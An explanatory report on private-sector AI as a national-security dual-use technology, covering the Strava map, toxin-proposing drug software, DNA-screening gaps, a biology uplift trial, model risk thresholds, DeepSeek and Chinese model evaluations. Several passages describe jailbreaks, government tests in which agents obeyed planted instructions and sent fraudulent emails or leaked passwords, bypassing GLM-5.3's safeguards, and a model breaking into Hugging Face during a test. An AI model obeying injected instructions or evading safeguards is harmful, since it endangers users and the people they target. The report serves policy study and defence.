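# Private-sector AI as a dual-use technology: unforeseen risks to national security and how governments watch for them

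## Dual-use technology and what governments can see of private AI

A dual-use technology is one that has both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor, for example, can generate electricity or produce plutonium for bombs. Export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before passing certain goods or know-how to foreigners, are mostly based on this meaning. Scientists and officials also use the term more broadly, for technology that can do either good or harm no matter who holds it. A laboratory method that helps one researcher make a vaccine may help another make a more dangerous virus. Artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use in both senses. Software that finds programming errors can help a firm fix them or help an intruder break in, whether the intruder is a soldier, a criminal or a student.

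Private companies build most advanced AI as commercial products, and governments have to work out what those products mean for national security, often after they are on the market. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes why governments tend to handle new technology badly in general. The benefits are usually expected, immediate and private, while the harms are usually unexpected, delayed and spread over everyone. Technology that is dual-use in the wide sense, meaning that it helps or harms depending on how people use it, is also harder to regulate. A rule against the technology is hard to pass and may restrict harmless uses, and a rule against the harmful use requires watching a great many users.

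### A fitness map that showed military bases

The problem is older than modern AI. In November 2017 Strava, a San Francisco company whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of a billion of its users' activities. The tracks were too dense to reveal much in North America and Europe, but in war zones, where few people besides soldiers and aid workers wore fitness trackers, they showed bases and patrol routes. Nathan Ruser, a student of international security in Australia, pointed this out on Twitter in January 2018. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reports that others identified a French base in Niger and an Italian one in Djibouti within days. Strava had left out activities that users marked as private and described the map as anonymous, but one researcher claimed to have used data from the company's website to follow a French soldier from a deployment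 back home.

The US military learned of the problem at the same time as the public. *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets* (Meyer, 2018) notes that the Pentagon had contributed to it by handing out thousands of trackers to fight obesity. The Chinese army's newspaper had already warned its readers about smart watches and fitness bands in 2015. In August 2018, about six months after Ruser's posts, the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location features in operational areas, according to a notice from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018).

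Hsu found no evidence in 2018 that anyone had used the map to hurt people, and many of the sites were already public knowledge. The risk remained, though. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reported that military officials had received reports of attacks on US forces in war zones that drew on commercially available location data. That August, *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, relayed a British investigation which found that more than 1,300 Strava users had shared workouts from US bases in the Middle East, most of them under their real names. One, a navy contractor, regularly ran around a base. His runs stopped for two days, then resumed at a local hotel. Six days later Iran attacked the base and bombed the hotel. One special-operations expert thought Iran was almost certainly watching the app. The timing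 is consistent with that, but Iran could have learned of the hotel in other ways.

### Models, and how people test them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer processes text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be, so some rules use it to determine when reporting is required. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

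The finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can yet tell everything it can do by inspecting them, so people have to test it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including what it could do for someone who means harm. For example, testers might give it programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or better tools may bring the ability out.

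Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, and they run filters on questions and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that safeguards need constant upkeep as models improve and that each firm decides for itself how much to do. If a company publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards.

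### Why AI is unlike reactors and satellites

European academics had the first ideas about nuclear energy, and the US government then built the bomb in the Manhattan Project. Private companies could not run nuclear power plants until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way, and by then officials had a decade of experience with the dangers. Governments also launched the first satellites, and commercial operators arrived later under licence. CNAS observes that in AI, companies lead even at the early stage, while people are still discovering what the technology can do. Governments are customers and would-be regulators, and they have no secret programme of comparable size to learn from.

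Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, make the same complaint. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* says that for most of the past eighty years the United States was often first to the breakthroughs that upset military balances, but that its laboratories now lack the scale of effort to avoid surprise. For comparison, it mentions a single $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing. The three are also asking for a large computing facility of their own, which gives them a reason to present the gap as wide, but the sums on the private side are hard to dispute.

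A language model is general-purpose. It drafts contracts, tutors children and writes code with the same parameters that might help an attacker, so regulators cannot require a license for the dangerous version and leave the harmless one alone. A centrifuge built to enrich uranium, by contrast, has few other uses, and inspectors know what to look for. CNAS identifies four outlets for AI models: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own use. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers who ask about security, while consumers often cannot judge it. CNAS is most concerned about visibility into the developer's own use, because a model that the company runs but has not released may receive no outside scrutiny.

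Training a frontier model takes a fortune in chips and electricity, but the result is a file that anyone who steals or downloads it can copy cheaply and move anywhere. AI also makes it cheap to try out ideas, which Generous and colleagues think changes the economics of weapons research. Their example is the search for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea in a year, for perhaps a million dollars. The researchers estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of the thousand may be worthless, but one success is enough when checking an answer costs almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for a problem like a new missile or a new virus, where every check means building something.

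Most of the people who understand these systems work for a few firms. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) describes a government still catching up on technical knowledge and a private sector with too little security expertise and commercial incentive to manage national security risks. An engineer who knows exactly what a model can do may not know which of its abilities an enemy would want, and an intelligence officer who could identify those abilities may not know the model has them.

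### Four ways an effect can be unforeseen

People use "unforeseen" for several situations that call for different kinds of watching:

- A model has an ability that nobody knew about until it existed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found software flaws in such numbers that it would not release the model to the public.
- Someone puts a known ability to an unexpected use, as when analysts read a map of jogging routes as a map of bases.
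- The ability reaches an unexpected user, such as a small group that gets help with a pathogen which once took a team of specialists.
- Many systems, firms or states react to one another. A government that fears a rival's lead of a few months in AI might bomb the rival's data centres.

Testing is the obvious way to catch a model's hidden abilities, but it will miss odd uses unless someone on the testing team thinks like an adversary, a skill more common among soldiers and spies than programmers. Unexpected users may show up in a company's customer records, but open-weight models have no such records. No test of a single model will reveal an arms race or a market panic, because neither is a property of the model.

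The evidence for the four risks is uneven. The Strava incident happened, but the strike on data centres is a scenario that Generous and colleagues raise because nobody knows where states would draw their red lines over AI. They wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, though this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

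David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his shortest version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". A technology's effects are hard to predict early because they depend on what people build with it and how they rearrange their lives around it. By the time the need for change is clear, change is expensive and slow because companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and both will fight to keep it. Collingridge drew on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

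AI seems to fit the first half well. Generous and colleagues say that there is "almost no ability to forecast" which AI breakthroughs will harm US security. They imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who has to predict, among other things, when computers will work out the shapes of proteins. In the standard competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, it would not have reached the level that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved until the 2070s. The exercise is slightly unfair, since the successes were chosen with hindsight and the analyst can only extend the past trend in a straight line. But an official planning a submarine to serve until late in the century has to assume some pace of scientific progress, and the past pace was the natural assumption.

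The second half of the dilemma applies unusually strongly to AI. A government can order a recall of cars, but not of an open-weight model once copies are on computers around the world. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews Collingridge's warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large data centres have most of these. He thought competition between firms or nations made the problem worse, because rivals stop looking for alternatives and rush to develop the technology they have already chosen.

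*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is the easiest to attack. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology need not bring new kinds of risk. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so a regulator could foresee the smog before the engine was invented. Society also sometimes copes when knowledge is limited. Aviation has grown steadily safer, and nuclear power, Collingridge's favourite example, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. These risks were manageable because they were concentrated in a limited number of facilities or in standardised equipment run by competent organisations, engineers added many layers of backup, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle.

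How far this reassurance applies to AI depends on the risk. Chemists know what a nerve agent does whether or not a computer suggested it, and security engineers understood software flaws long before any model could find them. In those areas the objection is good, and "nobody could have known" is a weak excuse. But the conditions that made aviation manageable only partly hold for AI. Data centres are few and large, but copies of a model are numerous and small, and there is no settled agreement on how strict to be. The article itself lists AI among loosely defined technologies, whose risks vary so much between uses that a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

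To retain some control over a technology, Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are quick and inexpensive to reverse. By that standard, a company does better to give a new model to a few hundred vetted users first than to publish its parameters, which it cannot undo.

### What a state can observe and what it can do

A government that wants to follow private AI has six main things to look at.

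- Chips and data centres are big, expensive and hungry for power, and few companies make the most advanced chips. They show who could train a large model, and say little about what the model can do.
- Company reports carry the best information, if companies send them. CNAS judged in 2025 that voluntary sharing in the United States was already running into trouble and would probably prove too little as openness became more costly.
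- Test results come from the developer, from outside researchers or from a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing arm. They cover only the models that testers can get at and the dangers they think to test for.
- Incidents are real evidence, and late.
- Intelligence services can look at foreign programmes, where the other sources mostly run out. Generous and colleagues warn against taking comfort from public silence, since a country with a decisive discovery would hide it.
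- Whistleblowers inside a company may know about an internal model long before any official does. CNAS has asked the US Congress to protect them better.

A government's options range from mild to forceful. The mildest is to ask companies for information, which is easy but depends on their goodwill. A government can also test models itself. CNAS wants CAISI to have the money and standing to do this for the whole federal government, while Generous and colleagues want something closer to a weapons programme, in which masses of AI agents on a supercomputer would search for ways to defeat US defences, because no theory predicts what the agents would find. The most forceful option is to require disclosure by law. CNAS would start with severe risks from companies' internal use of their models, the part of the business that customers and journalists are least likely to see.

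A government can restrict AI chips and models. Chips are the natural place to start because they cross borders as physical goods, and a government can also attach security conditions when it approves a data centre. Restrictions on models are harder to enforce. Generous and colleagues call safeguards "notoriously brittle", judge open models to be not far behind the best commercial ones, and note that the US government cannot control what foreign developers release. A government can also buy AI, and as a large customer it can insist on security that other buyers then get as well.

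A government can also prepare defences, on the assumption that some dangerous abilities will spread whatever anyone does. It can stockpile medical countermeasures and set up a way to distribute them fast, write response plans with AI companies, and hold exercises so that officials and company engineers meet before an emergency. These defences work no matter who built the model or where. They are hard to fund because governments, as Generous and colleagues note, have long been reluctant to spend on protection against threats that may never arrive.

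## Drug-discovery software that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses computer models to look for new medicines. Its software proposes molecules, estimates how well each might treat a disease and how poisonous it might be, and avoids the poisonous ones. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The talk was for a three-day meeting that the laboratory hosts every two years, where scientists and disarmament experts discuss how new research might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

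Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at the company tested this by having the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, running on a server in the company's offices, it proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these. The software rated many of the new molecules as more poisonous than the agents that armies have produced. The scientists made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. They presented the work in Switzerland, then published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with two outside specialists, one of them from the Spiez Laboratory. They left out the technical details.

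### Why the company had not thought of it

The scientists admitted they had been naive. They were vaguely aware of security worries about people who handle germs and poisons, but they worked on computers. They had spent decades treating toxicity as a defect to remove from a drug, and even projects on Ebola and nerve toxins had not made them think of weapons. Neither their training nor the customs of their field required them to. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina says of the experiment in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company had the dangerous ability all along, since any model that is good at recognising poisons can help someone find them.

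No rule would have alerted a government. Chemical weapons inspectors look at factories and stocks of chemicals, and the company had produced only a file. Export controls apply when something crosses a border. The training-compute thresholds that the United States introduced in 2023 were meant for far larger systems than a small firm's server can train. The company's software resembled free tools that anyone could download, and its data came from a public database, so there was no suspicious purchase to notice. Hundreds of other companies were using AI to design drugs at the time.

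### Designing a molecule and making one

The software only produced a list of molecules. Someone who wants a chemical weapon would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance without dying, and find a way to deliver it. The list was also based on predictions, and without laboratory tests, nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules are as toxic as the software estimated, or could be made at all. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called fear of such software unreasonable, given how many chemical warfare agents the world already has.

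Urbina and his colleagues conceded that an attacker would still need some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, but said that other commercial tools and services, which were weakly regulated, could help with parts of the later work. A design tool also does the search for toxic molecules, which would otherwise take skilled chemists a long time. It can also find substances that are not on any control list. The treaty on chemical weapons bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but suppliers and customs officers work from lists of names.

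Such software is probably most useful to a state that already employs weapons chemists and wants an agent its enemies will not recognise. A small group gains much less, because the old agents are deadly enough and production is the hard part. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence that the world became more dangerous in 2021, though it is much better evidence that competent people can overlook dangerous uses of their own product.

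### A gap in DNA screening

Researchers who need a stretch of DNA usually order it from a specialised company. Many of these companies screen orders for sequences linked to known dangers, which provides a checkpoint between design and production. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether AI tools that design proteins could defeat this screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past it.

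The US government learned of this at the workshop. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council arrived carrying the researchers' paper and advised them not to distribute it. The researchers then worked in confidence for ten months with partners in other organisations. Microsoft says the response was modelled on cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public only after it is fixed. The team sent what Microsoft calls a "patch" to DNA synthesis companies around the world. The resulting paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

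This went about as well as such a discovery can. The weakness was in software used by a limited number of companies, which had every reason to fix it, and the researchers could tell them before telling anyone else. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had no similar group to warn, because no single product controls whether a designed molecule gets made. The official gave good advice, but private organisations did nearly all the work. Their fix helps only where companies install it and screen their orders.

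### A trial with 153 novices

Another worry is that general-purpose language models might teach laboratory skills to people who have none. By 2025 the best models were beating experts on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models also help people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

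The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

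Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though never by a statistically significant margin. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success.

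The chat records suggest why the models helped so little. The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong answers when a task depended on choosing particular DNA fragments and reagents, and novices had no way to tell which answers were wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

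The trial does not show that AI models are harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters' estimates were also far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Most importantly, the models tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

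One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial started, which makes it harder for a funder's interests to influence the result.

### How Anthropic decides what is too dangerous

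A company that releases a new model every few weeks cannot run an eight-week trial on each one. Anthropic instead compares its models with two thresholds it has defined. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

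Anthropic classifies Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as CB-1 and calls this a conservative choice (Anthropic, 2026). It concedes, in discussing the related model Claude Mythos 5.1, that nobody can say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. The classification is compatible with the trial, because a company can reasonably apply safeguards before it has proof and the newer models are much stronger. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because experts who tried to misuse it found serious weaknesses. The model had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misdescribed research papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users outside the field did not catch.

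Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the expert tests behind that decision. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce participants' submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating how new its ideas were.

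Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubts that such tests will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it arrives. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. It knew of no automated test newer than May 2026 for the higher threshold.

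Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated version. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The *Risk Report* also acknowledges that the company's models may already give such actors significant help, so under the old wording Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed. The new wording is arguably a better description of what holds weapons programmes back, and Anthropic put extra biology safeguards on its strongest public models. But a government that relies on a company's thresholds should know that the company can rewrite them.

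Those safeguards can hinder ordinary science. A request about a toxin may come from someone developing a medicine, and Anthropic gives the example of a blood pressure drug developed from snake venom. But people with bad intentions can also present their work as normal research. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. It kept the blocks on dual-use work in fields such as virology. WDBO, an American news station, carried a report that Anthropic had found unnamed users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons.

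Anthropic can also be wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors talked to its models. The company did not know, and its first risk report, published in February, did not mention the problem. The Next Web reports that a later review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still revised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

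Unlike Anthropic, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals employed nobody to look for weapons risks, and the people who knew its software best saw the danger only after the Swiss laboratory asked about it. The laboratory had no legal power over the American company and no special knowledge of its product, but it had staff whose job was to think about weapons, and it invited the company to give a talk. Any government could ask the same question of firms too small to be covered by compute thresholds. This method depends on goodwill, because a company that suspects it will dislike the answer can decline the invitation.

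## DeepSeek and the spread of capable models outside US control

The Spiez Laboratory could invite an American company to a meeting, but the US government has no such access to DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, then among the best American models. DeepSeek published the parameters of both V3 and R1, so neither model could be withdrawn.

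American officials had expected export controls on chips to prevent this, or at least delay it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, including advanced chips. The next month the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, then designed the H800 for Chinese buyers. The chip exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to comply with the rules, until the department banned it too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Investors, meanwhile, had believed that better AI would always require buying many more chips.

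On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Much of the alarm was about a cost that DeepSeek had disclosed a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It states that this excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people took the figure for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

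Signs of DeepSeek's progress had been public for months, but few people connected them to the price of Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek had tested V3's two main design ideas in V2, which it published in May 2024, and it let people try an early version of R1 that November. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the company's engineers in his newsletter in 2024 and expected Chinese models to become as familiar as Chinese drones and electric cars.

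The episode is weaker evidence against chip controls than it seemed that week. DeepSeek used a chip that the first version of the rules allowed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

### How much computing V3 took

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, using parameter and token counts that developers often publish. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

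V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design that engineers call a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The United States then required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times as many as DeepSeek used. To reach that threshold in the same two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 62,000 chips instead of 2,048. Counting all 671 billion parameters would raise its total to only about 6 × 10²⁵. As a rough check, dividing the original estimate by the chip-hours of the main training run gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do.

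Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous ability requires a certain amount of computing. That amount falls whenever engineers find a more efficient method, and DeepSeek found several, including a way to do much of the arithmetic at lower precision. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. A government could lower the threshold, but it would then receive reports on many ordinary models, and the next efficiency improvement would make the new threshold outdated too. Thresholds are still useful as a first filter, but they don't reliably show which models are safe to ignore.

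A lower threshold would not have brought DeepSeek under the rule, which applied to companies under US jurisdiction. President Trump also revoked the order behind the rule on the day DeepSeek released R1.

### Distillation

A company short of chips can also train its model on the answers of someone else's. In this technique, called distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model to produce similar answers. Distillation is a normal technique, and DeepSeek used it to pass reasoning skills from its own R1 series to V3. American companies object when competitors distill their models on a large scale and against the terms of service.

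Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Filters run on the company's servers, so a student model that sees only the teacher model's answers doesn't copy them. The student could learn to refuse harmful requests from the teacher's refusals. But a developer who wants a model that programs well will ask programming questions and has little reason to keep the refusals, so safeguards have to be added separately.

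Observers disagree about how well distilled models match the originals. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that distilled models fall short of the originals but appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. He cited the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, as a counterexample.

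Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, fits the White House's description better. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If Fable blocks most hacking requests, its outputs would contain few hacking answers for K3 to learn from. Anthropic's safeguards would then have limited misuse by K3's users as well as by Anthropic's own customers, but this depends on an allegation by a government with a stake in the matter.

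### What government testers found

The US government had no early access to R1 and learned about it when everyone else did. But once the parameters were public, CAISI could run the models on its own computers without asking DeepSeek. CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

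The differences in security were much larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted hostile instructions in the material they read. The DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions. In simulations, some sent fraudulent emails or passed on users' passwords. These results suggest a risk to the models' users as well as to the people those users might target. There were also many more users by then, as downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

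Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", but Chinese models kept improving. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, CAISI scored DeepSeek's R1 at 26.7, DeepSeek's V3.1 at 36.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own tests put the model about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that success on hard questions counted for more. It also chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose tests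 their models do well on, or train on similar material, so the private results deserve more weight.

Safeguards vary among Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on that model and that it refused most openly malicious hacking questions. But it never refused when testers gave it a flaw and asked it to build an attack. CAISI adds that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals.

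By July 2026 the testers had become much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by the 27th. On the 23rd, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

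The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company networks on its own once someone got it inside. A real network with competent staff would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise actions likely to be detected. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

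### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

Two Chinese developers then took their own precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, which had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, withheld the model's parameters for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The extra work seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple methods to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same methods failed against its own protected models.

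Moonshot tried something that is harder to undo. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
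| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Training a model to stop refusing requests does not give it knowledge it never acquired, though someone with hacking data and enough computing power could still add that knowledge. Removing the obviously dangerous material roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, yet the released version still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor had three months earlier. Much of its hacking skill probably comes from ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot had every reason to improve. On a test of programming agents, the company reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If hacking ability improves with programming ability, removing dangerous material can only partly limit it.

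AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will therefore rent computing power from a cloud company, which may notice what they do, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can buy its own machines.

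### What a delay of a few months is worth

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, thinks governments should stop trying to hold these abilities back. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published in Foreign Policy in July 2026, he called a list of controls "futile", including limiting a model to chosen users, making it refuse certain questions, and putting export controls on chips or models, as Washington did for eighteen days with two Anthropic models. He argues that most such measures stop at a country's border and do nothing about a model that people run on their own machines. He put any American lead at a few months.

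Schneier also thinks the controls hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the company's staff could not use the best American models to analyse the attack because of those models' restrictions on hacking. They used GLM-5.2 instead. He wants Washington to promise not to ban models with strong hacking skills, so that defenders can use the best ones.

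Fasano and colleagues argue that a control can be worth having even though it is certain to fail eventually, provided that defenders use the time it gives them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later.

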